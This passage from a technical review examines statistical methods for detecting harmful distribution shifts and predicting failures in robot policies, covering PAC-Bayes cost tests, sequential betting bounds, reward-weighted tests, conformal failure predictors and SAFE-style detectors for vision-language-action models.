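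The comparison also favors the task-driven detectors, because they receive the cost of each flight while the novelty scores use only the policy's output from the depth images. We should expect detectors with that information to perform better. The experiment establishes that costs are the right quantity to look at, but testing whether PAC-Bayes is the best way to set the baseline would require a comparison with a detector that also uses costs and takes its baseline from held-out runs.

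### Wind and harder fields on a real drone

The hardware experiments used a Parrot Swing, a small drone that can hover like a quadrotor or fly like an aeroplane. The drone carried no depth camera, so Farid and colleagues tracked the obstacles with a motion-capture system and generated the depth image the drone would have received. They made ten flights in each setting.

They used a fan to create a disturbance that the image could not show, and kept the obstacles distributed as in training. Both detectors' scores rose with the wind speed and crossed the alarm threshold at the fan's full setting, about 5 metres per second. Ten flights were enough to detect the shift because the wind greatly worsened the policy's performance. Given the bound of 0.222, the average cost at full wind must have been above 0.6.

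The detectors raised no alarm with the fan off, and Farid and colleagues conclude that the move from simulation to the real drone was not harmful. The evidence for this is weak. Ten flights with an average cost of 0.5 would not have triggered an alarm either. The policy also received generated depth images, which lacked the noise of a real camera, and that noise usually causes much of the trouble when a policy leaves the simulator.

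They also flew the real drone through obstacle fields chosen to be harder, with smaller gaps. The p-value was at most 0.19 and ΔC was −0.11, so neither detector raised an alarm. Both figures imply an average cost of about 0.51 over the ten flights. That is more than three times the expected training cost, yet the test could not rule out chance. At that average, it would have needed about 18 flights to do so.

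This result was almost unavoidable with a 5% limit on false alarms, a loose inequality and only ten flights, so it does not show that the method failed.

### How often an alarm is right

Farid and colleagues write that if ΔC is positive, one can claim with at least 95% confidence that the expected cost has risen. This guarantee limits how often the detector raises an alarm when the shift is harmless. It does not imply that any given alarm has at most a 5% chance of being false, because that chance also depends on how common harmful shifts are.

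Imagine 1,000 deployments, of which 1% are harmful. The detector catches 80% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful deployments | 8 | 2 |
| 990 harmless deployments | about 50 | about 940 |

Of roughly 58 alarms, 8 (about 14%) are true, even though the detector meets its guarantee. If half of all deployments were harmful, about 94% of the same detector's alarms would be true.

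People have long mistaken the p-value for the probability of the hypothesis under test. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common errors in reading statistics, rejects this interpretation because the calculation assumes that the hypothesis is true. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined the consequences for software that detects computer break-ins. He argued that because break-ins are rare, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software.

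An operator who expects harm to be rare should choose a smaller α. If 1% of deployments are harmful and the detector catches 80% of them, half the alarms are true when the false positive rate is about 0.8%. Lowering α to that level raises the number of runs needed for an alarm by about 60%. With a bound of 0.1 and a failure rate of 0.3, for example, the number rises from 38 to about 60. The real false positive rate may also be far below the guaranteed one, as it was for the four-obstacle fields. If it were 0.1% and detection stayed at 80%, nearly nine in ten alarms would be true, but a detector that raises so few false alarms will often miss moderate harm.

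Lowering α does not change δ, the chance that the upper bound itself is wrong. Whether the bound holds is settled once, when the engineers train the policy, and the result applies to every robot that runs it. If the bound is too low, the whole fleet will raise too many false alarms, and even careful deployment will not reveal why. An engineer with many robots on one policy may therefore want a δ well below 0.01. Lowering δ loosens the bound only slightly, because the penalty depends on δ through a logarithm. With 10,000 environments and no divergence between prior and posterior, going from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the penalty only from 0.033 to 0.042.

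### What the method requires

The robot must have the cost of each run when the run ends. Farid and colleagues call this assumption "relatively benign", and for their examples it is. A depth sensor records the closest obstacle, and a camera or a force sensor can confirm that the gripper is holding a mug. The assumption is less benign for a robot that tidies a kitchen, because a person may have to judge whether it did the job properly, and errors in that judgement would affect the average cost.

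The new environments must also be independent draws from the deployment distribution. Ten flights through one room without moving the furniture provide very little information about the rest of the building.

The operator has to fix the number of runs in the batch beforehand. Farid and colleagues name this as a limitation and would like a version that accepts environments one at a time, which requires a different kind of test. They also point out that the robot has to incur the costs before the detector can respond to them, so it may have to fail before the detector can show that it is likely to fail. They suggest using predicted costs instead. That could avoid some of the failures, but the detector would then be only as reliable as the predictions.

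## Monitoring costs continuously during deployment

The batch detectors are valid only if the operator fixes the number of runs in advance and checks the result once. But costs arrive after each run, and few operators who see two failures in the first three runs will want to wait to find out whether something is wrong.

### Checking a fixed-sample test too often

Repeating a fixed-sample test after every run raises its false positive rate, because each test is another chance for random failures to trigger an alarm. Suppose a policy fails in 10% of runs both in training and at deployment, and the operator uses an exact binomial test at the 5% level. A single test after 20 runs has a 4.3% chance of a false alarm. If the operator instead tests after every run and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm by run 20 rises to 9.1%, because two failures in the first three runs, three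 in the first eight, four in the first 14 or five in the first 20 would each trigger an alarm.

Twenty independent tests would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Successive checks share most of their runs, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still grows with each check. If the expected cost equals the bound and the checks never end, a false alarm is certain, because the margin in a fixed-sample test shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the largest chance swings of an average shrink slightly more slowly and eventually exceed it. A false alarm is less likely for a policy whose true cost is well below the bound, as the drone's appears to be.

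Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrate the problem with a simulated coin that lands heads 60% of the time. They computed a standard lower limit on this percentage, which should exceed the true value in at most 10% of cases. The limit met that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. They then recomputed it as the data came in, over 1,000 sequences of 1,000 tosses each. The fraction of sequences in which the limit had exceeded 60% at least once soon passed 10%.

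One fix is to divide the permitted error probability among the checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas try two schedules, one that halves the share at each check and one that makes it proportional to 1/i² at check i. If the total is 5%, the twentieth check gets about 0.000005% under the first schedule and 0.008% under the second. Under the halving schedule, the margin never shrinks because the checks become stricter fast enough to cancel the benefit of the extra data. The second schedule does better, but its limits were still looser than those of a method designed for continuous checking. Both schedules are stricter than necessary because they add up the error probabilities as if no two checks could raise a false alarm on the same sequence.

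### A lower bound that holds after every run

Podkopaev and Ramdas's own test compares two bounds. The first is an upper bound U on the expected cost in training, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. They compute it from held-out data, though a PAC-Bayes bound would serve as well. The second is a lower bound L(t) on the expected cost at deployment, recomputed after each run t. It is time-uniform, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ′ it is correct after every run at once, however long the deployment lasts. The test raises an alarm as soon as

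L(t) > U + ε

where ε is the tolerance. The permitted errors add up as they did for ΔC, so if the expected cost has risen by no more than ε, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ + δ′. The operator can look as often as they like and stop whenever they like. There is no "not worse" output, so if nothing is wrong the test simply carries on.

A bound that is right at every moment sounds expensive, but one construction, which Podkopaev and Ramdas take from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, makes it fairly cheap. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the expected cost is above some value m. After t runs the gambler's wealth is

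(1 + λ₁(c₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(c₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₜ(cₜ − m))

where cᵢ is the cost of run i and λᵢ is the size of the bet, chosen before that run. If the expected cost is m or less, the wealth cannot grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ′ to at most δ′. The lower bound L(t) is the smallest m against which the gambler has not yet reached 1/δ′.

Suppose the mug-grasping policy, with its bound of 0.1, is monitored using m = 0.1, δ′ = 0.05 and a constant bet of 2. Each failure multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each success multiplies it by 0.8. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20, so three failures in a row are enough. If the failure rate has risen to 0.3, the alarm takes between about 20 and 26 runs on average. The batch test needed 38 runs for roughly an even chance of detecting the same harm, although much of that difference comes from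 its use of Hoeffding's inequality. More importantly, the operator no longer has to guess n, because the same test detects a total breakdown in three runs and keeps collecting evidence if the harm is milder.

The size of the bet still affects how quickly the method detects a shift. A bet of 2 suits a failure rate of 0.3, but at a rate of 0.2 it would need over 100 runs on average, compared with roughly 70 to 80 for a bet of about 1.1. The new failure rate isn't known in advance, so in practice the method sets each bet using the costs of earlier runs. The guarantee holds for any such rule, as long as the bet on a run doesn't depend on that run's cost.

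With ε at 0.05, a rise in the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.12 will probably never trigger an alarm, but the tolerance also slows the detection of serious harm. The gambler must bet against 0.15 instead of 0.1, so a failure rate of 0.3 takes about twice as many runs to detect, even with the best possible bets. Any gap between U and the true training cost, such as the drone's 0.07, acts as a further, unintended tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a relative tolerance, such as a 10% rise over the training cost, or a fixed limit that doesn't depend on the training cost.

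Podkopaev and Ramdas ran their experiments on image classifiers, using the loss as the cost. They trained one network on clean handwritten digits, then tested for a 10-percentage-point rise in its error rate when the images were blurred, overlaid with a zigzag or shifted sideways. Only the shifted digits consistently set off the alarm, and this held when they retrained the network five times. Human judgement would have got this wrong, because a person would find the shifted digits the easiest of the three to read. In a second experiment they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. A task-driven detector should distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones in this way.

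### Drift and late changes

Conditions usually keep changing during deployment as floors wear, seasons pass, and people move the furniture. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore define harm using the running cost, the average of the expected costs of all runs so far. Each run may come from a different distribution. The shift is harmful if the running cost ever exceeds the training cost by more than ε.

The betting bound is not valid here because it assumes that every run has the same expected cost. Large bets placed during one bad week could trigger an alarm even if the average cost since deployment stayed acceptable. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a bound from Howard and colleagues, which is based on the difference between each cost and its own expected value. These differences average out to zero even when the expected values change, so drift does not invalidate the bound. The bound is tighter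 when each cost is close to the average of the earlier ones. The runs must still be independent. In a simulation where the mix of classes changed every 200 samples, the resulting test consistently detected the rise in running cost.

A running average reacts slowly to a change because it includes all the earlier runs. Suppose a policy fails in 10% of its first 200 runs, then something breaks and the rate jumps to 30%. With a tolerance of 0.05, the running cost doesn't reach 0.15 until 67 runs after the change. If the change comes after 1,000 good runs, it takes 334. Until then the deployment counts as harmless by the definition, so even a perfect test wouldn't flag it, and a real test would need more runs still. Detection is therefore slowest for robots with a long record of good work, which is a problem because hardware wears out with use.

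One remedy is to start a new test at every run and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. A test that started around the time of the change includes few earlier good runs to dilute the evidence. But the guarantee is much weaker, because it no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It only ensures that the average time until a false alarm is at least 1/δ′ runs. At δ′ = 0.05 that is 20 runs, which is hardly usable. Raising it to 1,000 runs requires δ′ = 0.001, and detecting a failure rate of 0.3 against a bound of 0.1 then takes about 45 runs after the change instead of 20.

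Other sequential tests check for any change in a data stream. Podkopaev and Ramdas examined one family, conformal test martingales, which test whether the order of the observations matters. These tests responded in much the same way to slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift, even though they used a score that reflects the classifier's errors. They also missed a harmful shift that was present from the first sample, because the shifted samples all resembled each other. Such a test would miss a robot that performs badly from its first day in a new building for the same reason.

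### Reading rewards within a run

The methods described so far use one number per run. A run often contains much more information, especially for policies trained by reinforcement learning, where the simulator gives a reward at every time step. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) uses these rewards to detect a decline sooner, sometimes before the first run has finished. The paper calls a run an episode and counts a drop in reward as harm.

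Adding up the rewards gives every step equal weight, although some steps are far noisier than others. Suppose a run has two independent steps, and the reward normally varies by 1 (its standard deviation) at the first and by 10 at the second. If both rewards fall by 1, the total falls by 2, which is hard to detect because the total normally varies by about 10. If the second step is instead given a weight of 0.01, the weighted total falls by 1.01 and normally varies by about 1. The fall is then about five times larger relative to normal variation, so a test needs about 1/25 as many runs to detect it.

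Real steps are also correlated, so Greenberg and Mannor take the weights from the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each step's reward varies and how closely each pair of steps moves together. If X is the list of rewards, their statistic is

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

where 1 is a list of ones. For independent steps, this divides each reward by its variance, as in the example. For correlated steps, the inverse also allows for the information that steps share. The test raises an alarm if s is unusually low. Greenberg and Mannor prove that if the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and fall by the same amount at every step, no other test with the same false positive rate detects the fall more often. Without the normal distribution, the weighted test is still at least as good as the plain mean when there are many runs, but the uniform fall remains an assumption.

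They estimate Σ from recorded runs in the original environment. The main experiments used 3,000 to 10,000 runs, although about 300 gave reasonable results on one task. They also use these recordings to set the alarm threshold, with a bootstrap procedure that draws whole episodes at random, with replacement, and strings them together into an imaginary deployment. The procedure runs every check the real monitor would make on that sequence and records the smallest p-value. After many repetitions, the threshold is set at the value that only 5% of these smallest p-values fall below. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations between their steps, which shuffling individual rewards would destroy.

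In the experiments, the monitor kept the false alarm rate near 5% per 30 episodes on two tasks and per 50 on the third, even with 10 to 40 checks per episode. This is a weaker limit than Podkopaev and Ramdas's, which bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If successive stretches of 30 episodes were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 300 episodes would be about 40%. In exchange, the monitor uses only recent episodes, in a short window of three or five and a long one of 30 or 50, so earlier good performance does not hide a new fault for long.

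The three tasks are standard simulations. In Pendulum the policy keeps a pole upright, in HalfCheetah a two-dimensional cheetah runs as fast as possible, and in Humanoid a human figure walks without falling. Greenberg and Mannor changed masses, lengths, gravity or the control cost (a penalty for using force) and ran each test 100 times per scenario. The weighted tests detected every increase in control cost, usually within a few episodes. On Pendulum, a test on the plain mean reward missed increases ranging from 110% to 300% of the original cost.

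The plain mean did so badly on Pendulum because the variance of the reward differs between steps by up to five orders of magnitude. On HalfCheetah, the later steps are noisier, and in some scenarios the plain mean detected more from the first 100 steps than from ten complete episodes of 1,000 steps each.

The control-cost results are less relevant to robots than they seem. Raising the penalty for force changes how the robot is scored but not what it does, because the policy and the physics stay the same. The scenarios with altered masses and lengths are closer to a real shift, and their results are more mixed.

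When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pendulum's pole, the average reward went up, yet the weighted test raised an alarm. Rewards had risen at the noisy steps but fallen at the quiet ones, which carry nearly all the weight. In the two-step example, if the quiet reward falls by 2 and the noisy one rises by 5, the total rises by 3 while the weighted total drops by 1.95, nearly two standard deviations. With a longer pole, some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the weighted test failed to detect the drop.

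Greenberg and Mannor count the alarm on the short pole as an advantage, since it may reveal a small change before it becomes damaging. Under the task-driven definition it is a false alarm, because the policy earns more reward than before. The weighted test gets its extra power by weighting each step's reward by how predictable the step is, so it does not measure performance itself. The weighted reward and performance agree when rewards fall evenly across steps, but rewards may fall unevenly. The bootstrap does not prevent this kind of false alarm, because it limits false alarms only when the environment has not changed at all. Greenberg and Mannor leave for future work a version of the test that permits a small decline.

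A more robust variant runs the plain mean, an older multivariate test and a partial version of the weighted test side by side. It performed reasonably well in every scenario, including the long pole. But it raises an alarm if any of its parts does, so it reduces missed harm without preventing alarms like the one on the short pole. An operator who cares about the strict definition could treat the weighted test as an early warning and wait for the plain mean to confirm it, though this would lose much of the weighted test's speed.

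Continuous monitoring also requires a reward at every step during deployment. A simulator provides one automatically, but a physical robot that picks up mugs may not receive a reward until it has lifted or dropped the mug.

### A few true outcomes and many predicted ones

Noise can be reduced without changing what the test measures. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, start from Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and suppose that true outcomes are scarce because a person has to provide them. A second model predicts the missing ones. At each time step there are a few scored cases, where the true cost is known, and many unscored cases. The estimate of the expected cost is

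η × (average predicted cost, unscored cases) + (average true cost, scored cases) − η × (average predicted cost, scored cases)

The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on predictions. Suppose η is 1 and the predicted cost averages 0.2 over the unscored cases. On the scored cases, the true cost averages 0.3 and the predicted cost averages 0.1, so the predictions were too low by 0.2 on average. The estimate adds this 0.2 correction to the 0.2 average from the unscored cases, giving 0.4.

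The scored and unscored cases come from the same distribution, so the two predicted terms cancel on average, however inaccurate the predictor is. The estimate is therefore unbiased, the same kind of time-uniform bound applies to it, and the limit on false alarms still holds.

A bad predictor can still delay the alarm. The estimate for a single time step can now range from −η to 1 + η. With η at 1, that range is three times as wide as an ordinary cost's, and the bound has to account for this. Predictions speed up detection only if they track the true costs closely enough to outweigh the effect of the wider range. Zhang and colleagues adjust η over time, raising it when predicted and true costs have recently moved together. They compute it only from earlier time steps because using the current data would invalidate the guarantee.

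Their experiments monitored an image classifier, language models that answer questions, and a wireless receiver, but no robot. For the classifier and language models, each time step had one scored case and 15 unscored ones, and the permitted false alarm probability was a generous 25%. The table gives approximate times.

| | Running loss passes the limit | Alarm with predictions | Alarm with true outcomes only |
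|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Harder questions from step 200 | 280 | 500 | 530 |

The predictions shortened the delay between passing the limit and raising an alarm by about 20% on the photographs and 12% on the questions. With one scored case per step, this meant 40 fewer true outcomes were needed on the photographs and 30 fewer on the questions. These reductions are small, and the one on the photographs required over 11,000 unscored photographs. A third monitor, which used no true outcomes, did not raise an alarm on the photographs during the experiment.

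Better predictors led to earlier alarms. On the question-answering task with η fixed at 1, the average alarm time was 461 steps with the strongest predictor and 528 with the weakest, which was almost no improvement over using true outcomes alone. Adjusting η reduced these times to 450 and 509. Because the running average has a long memory, it did not pass the limit until 80 steps after the questions became harder at step 200.

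### What robot runs would require

Zhang and colleagues mention robotics as future work, and applying their method there is simple in principle. Each case becomes a complete run, a person scores a few runs from video, and a failure predictor or a vision-language model predicts the cost of the others. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow outcomes to arrive late and in batches, so the person need not score runs as they happen.

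Choosing which runs to score is the hard part, because the correction works only if they are a random sample of all runs at that time step. People tend to review runs that look suspicious or ended in a complaint, which would bias the estimate towards harm. Interventions can also bias it: if a supervisor takes over whenever a crash looks likely, the true cost of those runs is never known, and leaving them out would make the policy look safer than it is. Counting every intervention as a failure avoids this, as long as the training runs used to set U followed the same rule.

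Runs from robots at many sites are closer to independent than consecutive runs in one kitchen, although a software update or a cold morning would still affect all the robots at once.

If robot runs behaved like the questions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an alarm at step 500 would take 8,000 runs, 500 of them scored. Sixteen robots that each finish a run every five minutes would get there in under two days, but a single robot would need about four weeks of continuous operation. For a single robot, the plain sequential test on true costs seems the better choice, because at one scored run per step it would have needed about 530 runs, all of them scored.

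## Failure predictors trained on recorded failures

Tests on costs can show that a policy performs worse on average in a new place, but only after the robot has completed runs there, some of them failures. A failure predictor estimates during a run whether that run will fail, so the robot may be able to stop before it crashes. The most direct way to build one is to record many runs, including many failures, and train a network to distinguish the failures from the successes.

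Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, train a failure predictor on recorded failures of a black-box policy, one that the engineer can run but need not understand or retrain. The batch tests on costs required the engineer to train the policy in a particular way, because their baseline came from a PAC-Bayes bound on the policy. Here the bound applies to the predictor, so the policy can be any network.

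### One run, one data point

The researchers run the policy once in each training environment, record the robot's sensor observations, and label the run 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. The predictor is a network that takes the last few observations and outputs 0 or 1 at every time step. A single 1 before the failure counts as a prediction that the run will fail. A false negative is a failed run with no warning before the failure, and a false positive is a successful run with at least one warning.

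Farid and colleagues then reduce each run to one number, 1 if the prediction for that run was wrong and 0 if it was right. These numbers are independent, unlike the frames within a run, so the PAC-Bayes theorem applies with predictors in place of policies. But 10,000 runs of 100 frames each count as only 10,000 data points rather than a million.

### Why the best predictor may never predict a failure

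The simplest quantity to bound is the misclassification error, the fraction of runs for which the prediction is wrong. If failures are rare, a predictor can make this small by ignoring them. Farid and colleagues show this with a toy case that has only one step. The robot observes a number o, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A second number e, drawn independently from the same range, stays hidden. The policy fails if

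o + e ≥ c

When c = 1, the chance of failure is o/2 for a positive o and zero for a negative one, so failure is never more likely than success, whatever the robot observes. To make the fewest errors, the predictor should therefore always predict success. It then misses every failure, and failures make up 12.5% of runs. More data would not help, because no predictor has a lower misclassification error.

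The repair is to weight the two error rates separately:

weighted error = (1 − λ) × false negative rate + λ × false positive rate

The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, the best predictor in the toy case warns whenever o is above 0.25. It catches about 94% of failures and raises a false alarm in about 29% of successful runs. Its misclassification error is 27%, more than double that of the predictor that never warns, but few people would prefer the latter.

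Bounding the weighted error takes an extra step. The false negative rate is the fraction of failures the predictor misses, so computing it requires dividing by the policy's failure rate, which the engineer can only estimate from the same training runs. Farid and colleagues instead divide by a lower bound on that rate, which slightly overstates the error but makes the PAC-Bayes proof possible. They call the result a class-conditional bound, and setting λ to 0 makes it a bound on the false negative rate alone.

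This bound is much looser when failures are rare, so a better policy's failure predictor is harder to certify. With 10,000 environments, δ at 0.01 and no divergence between prior and posterior, the ordinary PAC-Bayes penalty is 0.022. For the false negative rate of a policy that fails in a quarter of its runs, the penalty is four times this plus 0.066 for uncertainty about the failure rate, or about 0.16. For a policy that fails in 1% of runs, the penalty is above 2, which makes the bound useless because the rate cannot exceed 1. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a 99.9% success rate may need very many training runs.

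### Drones and mugs

The drone experiments again used the Parrot Swing, with depth images generated from motion-capture data. The predictor received the four latest images, at 20 images per second. The drone needs about half a second to stop, so a useful warning has to come ten images before the crash.

In the standard setting, the obstacles stood in random places. In the harder setting, the researchers placed extra obstacles behind the first ones, hidden from the drone's starting position. The policy chose its manoeuvre from the first image, so it could not account for the hidden obstacles, but the predictor kept receiving images as the drone flew around the corner.

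| Setting | Policy's failure rate | Bound on predictor's error | True error in simulation | Errors in real flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.253 | 0.128 | 0.101 | 1 of 15 |
| Hidden obstacles | 0.514 | 0.154 | 0.125 | 2 of 15 |

The bounds are within 0.03 of the true errors, and the predictors are far better than a constant guess, which would be wrong in about 25% of runs in the standard setting and 49% in the other. All three errors in the real flights were false alarms. Farid and colleagues checked the alarms by repeating each interrupted flight with the predictor switched off and watching whether the drone crashed.

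The predictor missed no failures in 30 flights, but this is limited evidence of its reliability because only 11 of those flights would have failed. A predictor that misses 19% of failures would still catch all 11 about one time in ten.

In the second experiment, a robot arm with a camera on its wrist had to lift one of three mugs from a table. A run failed if the arm did not lift the mug or if the gripper hit it with more than 20 newtons of force. The researchers took three versions of the policy from different stages of its training and tested each predictor in 30 trials on a physical arm, using 18 mugs.

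| Policy's failure rate in simulation | Bound on predictor's error | Errors in real trials | Failures missed in real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.124 | 0.087 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.223 | 0.130 | 4 of 30 | 1 of 7 |
| 0.485 | 0.142 | 4 of 30 | 1 of 12 |

The middle predictor's error on hardware, 0.133, is slightly above its bound. With 30 trials, this difference is too small to be meaningful, and the bound covers only the simulator's mugs.

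All the failures in the training data came from simulation. Farid and colleagues used 10,000 environments to train the drone predictor's prior and another 10,000 to train its posterior, so in the standard setting the predictor learned from roughly 5,000 simulated crashes. Nobody could collect that many on a physical drone. Simulation is an easy way to collect failures if the simulator reproduces the ways the real robot fails.

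### A warning threshold from thirty unsafe cases

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, need far fewer examples because they start with an existing forecasting model, such as one that predicts the paths of nearby cars, rather than training a predictor from scratch. They compute a safety score from the forecast, for instance the predicted distance to the nearest car, and use the examples only to learn how low the score must be before the system warns the driver.

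To set this threshold, they collect forecasts together with what really happened, and keep the M cases that turned out to be unsafe. For a new forecast, and leaving ties aside, they compute

q = (number of unsafe cases with a lower score + 1) / (M + 1)

and issue a warning if q is at most 1 − ε. The false negative rate is then at most ε + 1/(M + 1).

Suppose M is 29 and the target is 5%. Then ε is 0.05 − 1/30, or about 0.017, and the system warns unless the new forecast looks safer than all 29 recorded unsafe cases. If the new situation is unsafe and exchangeable with the recorded ones, the system misses it with probability 1/30. This is the conformal quantile rule applied to unsafe cases instead of successful runs, so it limits missed failures instead of false alarms.

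Nothing limits the false alarms, which depend on how well the score separates safe situations from unsafe ones. A poor forecasting model leaves the false negative guarantee intact but makes the system warn more often, in the worst case all the time. Too few examples have the same effect. Luo and colleagues prove that a rule based only on the ranking of scores, with T unsafe examples and a false negative rate of at most ε, has a false positive rate of at least

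1 − (T + 1)ε

With nine unsafe examples and a 5% target, at least half of all safe situations would trigger a warning.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a robotic grasping system and on two sets of recorded driving data, usually with about 50 unsafe examples. The guarantee held, and in many set-ups the false positive rate was below 1%. The driving data came from real roads, and they counted a situation as unsafe if another vehicle came closer than a set distance, adjusted for direction of travel. These examples were near misses rather than crashes. Near misses are much more common than collisions, so using them is a sensible way to get unsafe examples before serious harm occurs, as long as they resemble the collisions people worry about.

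### A guarantee for this predictor or for the average one

A PAC-Bayes bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, so an engineer with one training set can be fairly sure that the bound holds for it. The conformal guarantee holds only on average over training sets, so some sets produce a threshold that misses too many failures, while others produce one that misses fewer.

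In the example with 29 unsafe cases, the average false negative rate is 3.3%, below the target of 5%. But if the cases are independent, the chance that all 29 fall outside the safest-looking 5% of unsafe situations is 0.95²⁹, or about 23%. When that happens, the threshold is too low and the system misses more than 5% of unsafe situations for as long as it stays in use. When Farid and colleagues applied conformal prediction to their toy case, the average over training sets also met the 5% target, but many individual predictors did not.

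Luo and colleagues argue that the stronger guarantee requires many more unsafe examples. They calculate that the number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε for conformal prediction and 1/ε² for the standard approach. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the standard approach would need about 920.

This exaggerates the gap, because the 920 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is very loose for error rates near zero. If the system warns unless a forecast looks safer than all M recorded unsafe cases, the chance of a false negative rate above 5% is 0.95 to the power M, which falls below 1% at M = 90. So for a single threshold on a score chosen beforehand, the high-probability guarantee takes about three times as many unsafe examples as Luo and colleagues recommend, not thirty times. It also causes some extra false alarms, since the threshold rises with the number of cases. Farid and colleagues need thousands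 of environments because they train a whole network and certify it on the same runs.

Conformal prediction makes the weaker assumption that each new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones. The new cases need not be independent of each other. Luo and colleagues give the example of a car that passes through several related situations on one drive. The guarantee holds for each situation separately, but the system might miss several of them together. They suggest this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, and more to a company with a large fleet.

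### When the deployment distribution changes

Both guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Farid and colleagues state this assumption and leave out-of-distribution environments to future work. The assumption may be reasonable for predicting individual failures in a familiar setting, but it makes the guarantees of little use for detecting harmful shifts, because the bound on the predictor's error no longer applies once the distribution changes.

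How much this matters depends on the kind of change. Suppose a predictor misses 20% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successes. If failures are more common in a new building, but the sensor readings within failures and within successes are distributed as before, these two rates stay the same. The misclassification error still rises, from about 9% at a failure rate of 0.25 to 14% at 0.6, and could exceed its bound. Class-conditional guarantees, including the one from Luo and colleagues, still hold under this kind of shift, which is another reason to prefer them.

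Failure predictors trained on recorded failures are unreliable on new kinds of failure. A predictor trained on simulated crashes into visible obstacles has no examples of a gust pushing a drone sideways, so it might miss every crash of that kind even though its certified false negative rate is low.

Luo and colleagues point out that their method needs little enough data for an engineer to collect a new set after a shift. But someone must first notice the shift, and the robot must then get into perhaps 30 unsafe situations in the new place. By then, a test on costs would often have raised an alarm. With a bound of 0.1, the batch test detects a failure rate of 0.3 after about 12 failures. The new examples would therefore come too late to reveal the shift, though they would still help to prevent later failures.

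### Reading a policy's internal features

The problem is more pressing for vision-language-action policies, large networks such as OpenVLA that follow written instructions. People use them because they can attempt tasks they were not trained on. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju et al., 2025) reports that these policies succeed up to 80–90% of the time on familiar tasks but only 30–60% on new ones, and that recording failures for every new instruction is impractical. A novelty detector would not solve this, since every new task is unfamiliar and the policy still succeeds at many of them.

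Gu and colleagues train one failure detector on several tasks and test it on others. Its input is the policy's internal features, the numbers in its last layer just before it produces an action. A small network g turns the features e at each time step into a number, a function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the detector adds up the results:

s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

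Training pushes this score up in failed runs and down in successful ones. It requires only a label for each run, not the moment of failure. Another version replaces the sum with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step. Either version adds less than a millisecond to each of the policy's decisions.

The detector is based on the idea that failures in different tasks may produce similar features inside the policy. Gu and colleagues plotted these features for a policy called π0-FAST on ten simulated tasks, and those from failing runs clustered in one region regardless of the task. However, the simulated failures were fairly uniform. Typically, the policy's actions became unstable and the arm moved into odd positions outside the camera's view. On a real arm with more varied tasks, the same kind of plot did not separate failures from successes.

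Averaged over four simulated benchmarks, the summing version detected failures on unseen tasks with an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.74 for the best alternative, a nearest-neighbour method that compares features with the closest recorded ones. For the real arm, the researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and held out three tasks at a time for testing. The nearest-neighbour method scored 0.80 on training tasks but only 0.60 on unseen ones. No method exceeded 0.64 on unseen tasks, which is too weak to rely on given that chance is 0.5.

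These failures are real, but they come from laboratory runs that the researchers collected until they had equal numbers of successes and failures. A deployed robot would have a different failure rate and probably different failures.

The simulator that Gu and colleagues used ends a run as soon as the task succeeds but lets failed runs continue to the time limit, so a detector could get a perfect score just by counting time steps. They therefore cut all runs of a task to the length of its shortest run before comparing scores.

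*SAFE* counts an alarm as correct if it comes at any time during a failed run, whereas Farid and colleagues require it to come before the failure. Gu and colleagues report that some alarms may precede the failure, but in their examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. Such an alarm does not predict the failure, though it can still save time or prevent further damage.

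The alarm threshold comes from successful runs on the training tasks. It has a conformal limit on false alarms, which relies on new runs resembling those successful ones. On unseen tasks, the false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level in two benchmarks and exceeded it in the other three.

### Training on disturbed scenes

If a detector fails under shift because its training runs contain no shifts, one response is to create runs that do. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) add objects unrelated to the task, reword the instructions, or do both, and then run the policy again. They label each new run by its outcome, since the disturbance may change what the policy does. They use the new and original runs together to train a *SAFE*-style detector and set its threshold.

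Disturbing the scenes also produces more failures, which are otherwise rare when the policy is good. In simulation, the policy π0 failed in 16 of the 452 original training runs. The disturbed scenes added 87 runs, 15 of which failed, nearly doubling the number of failures.

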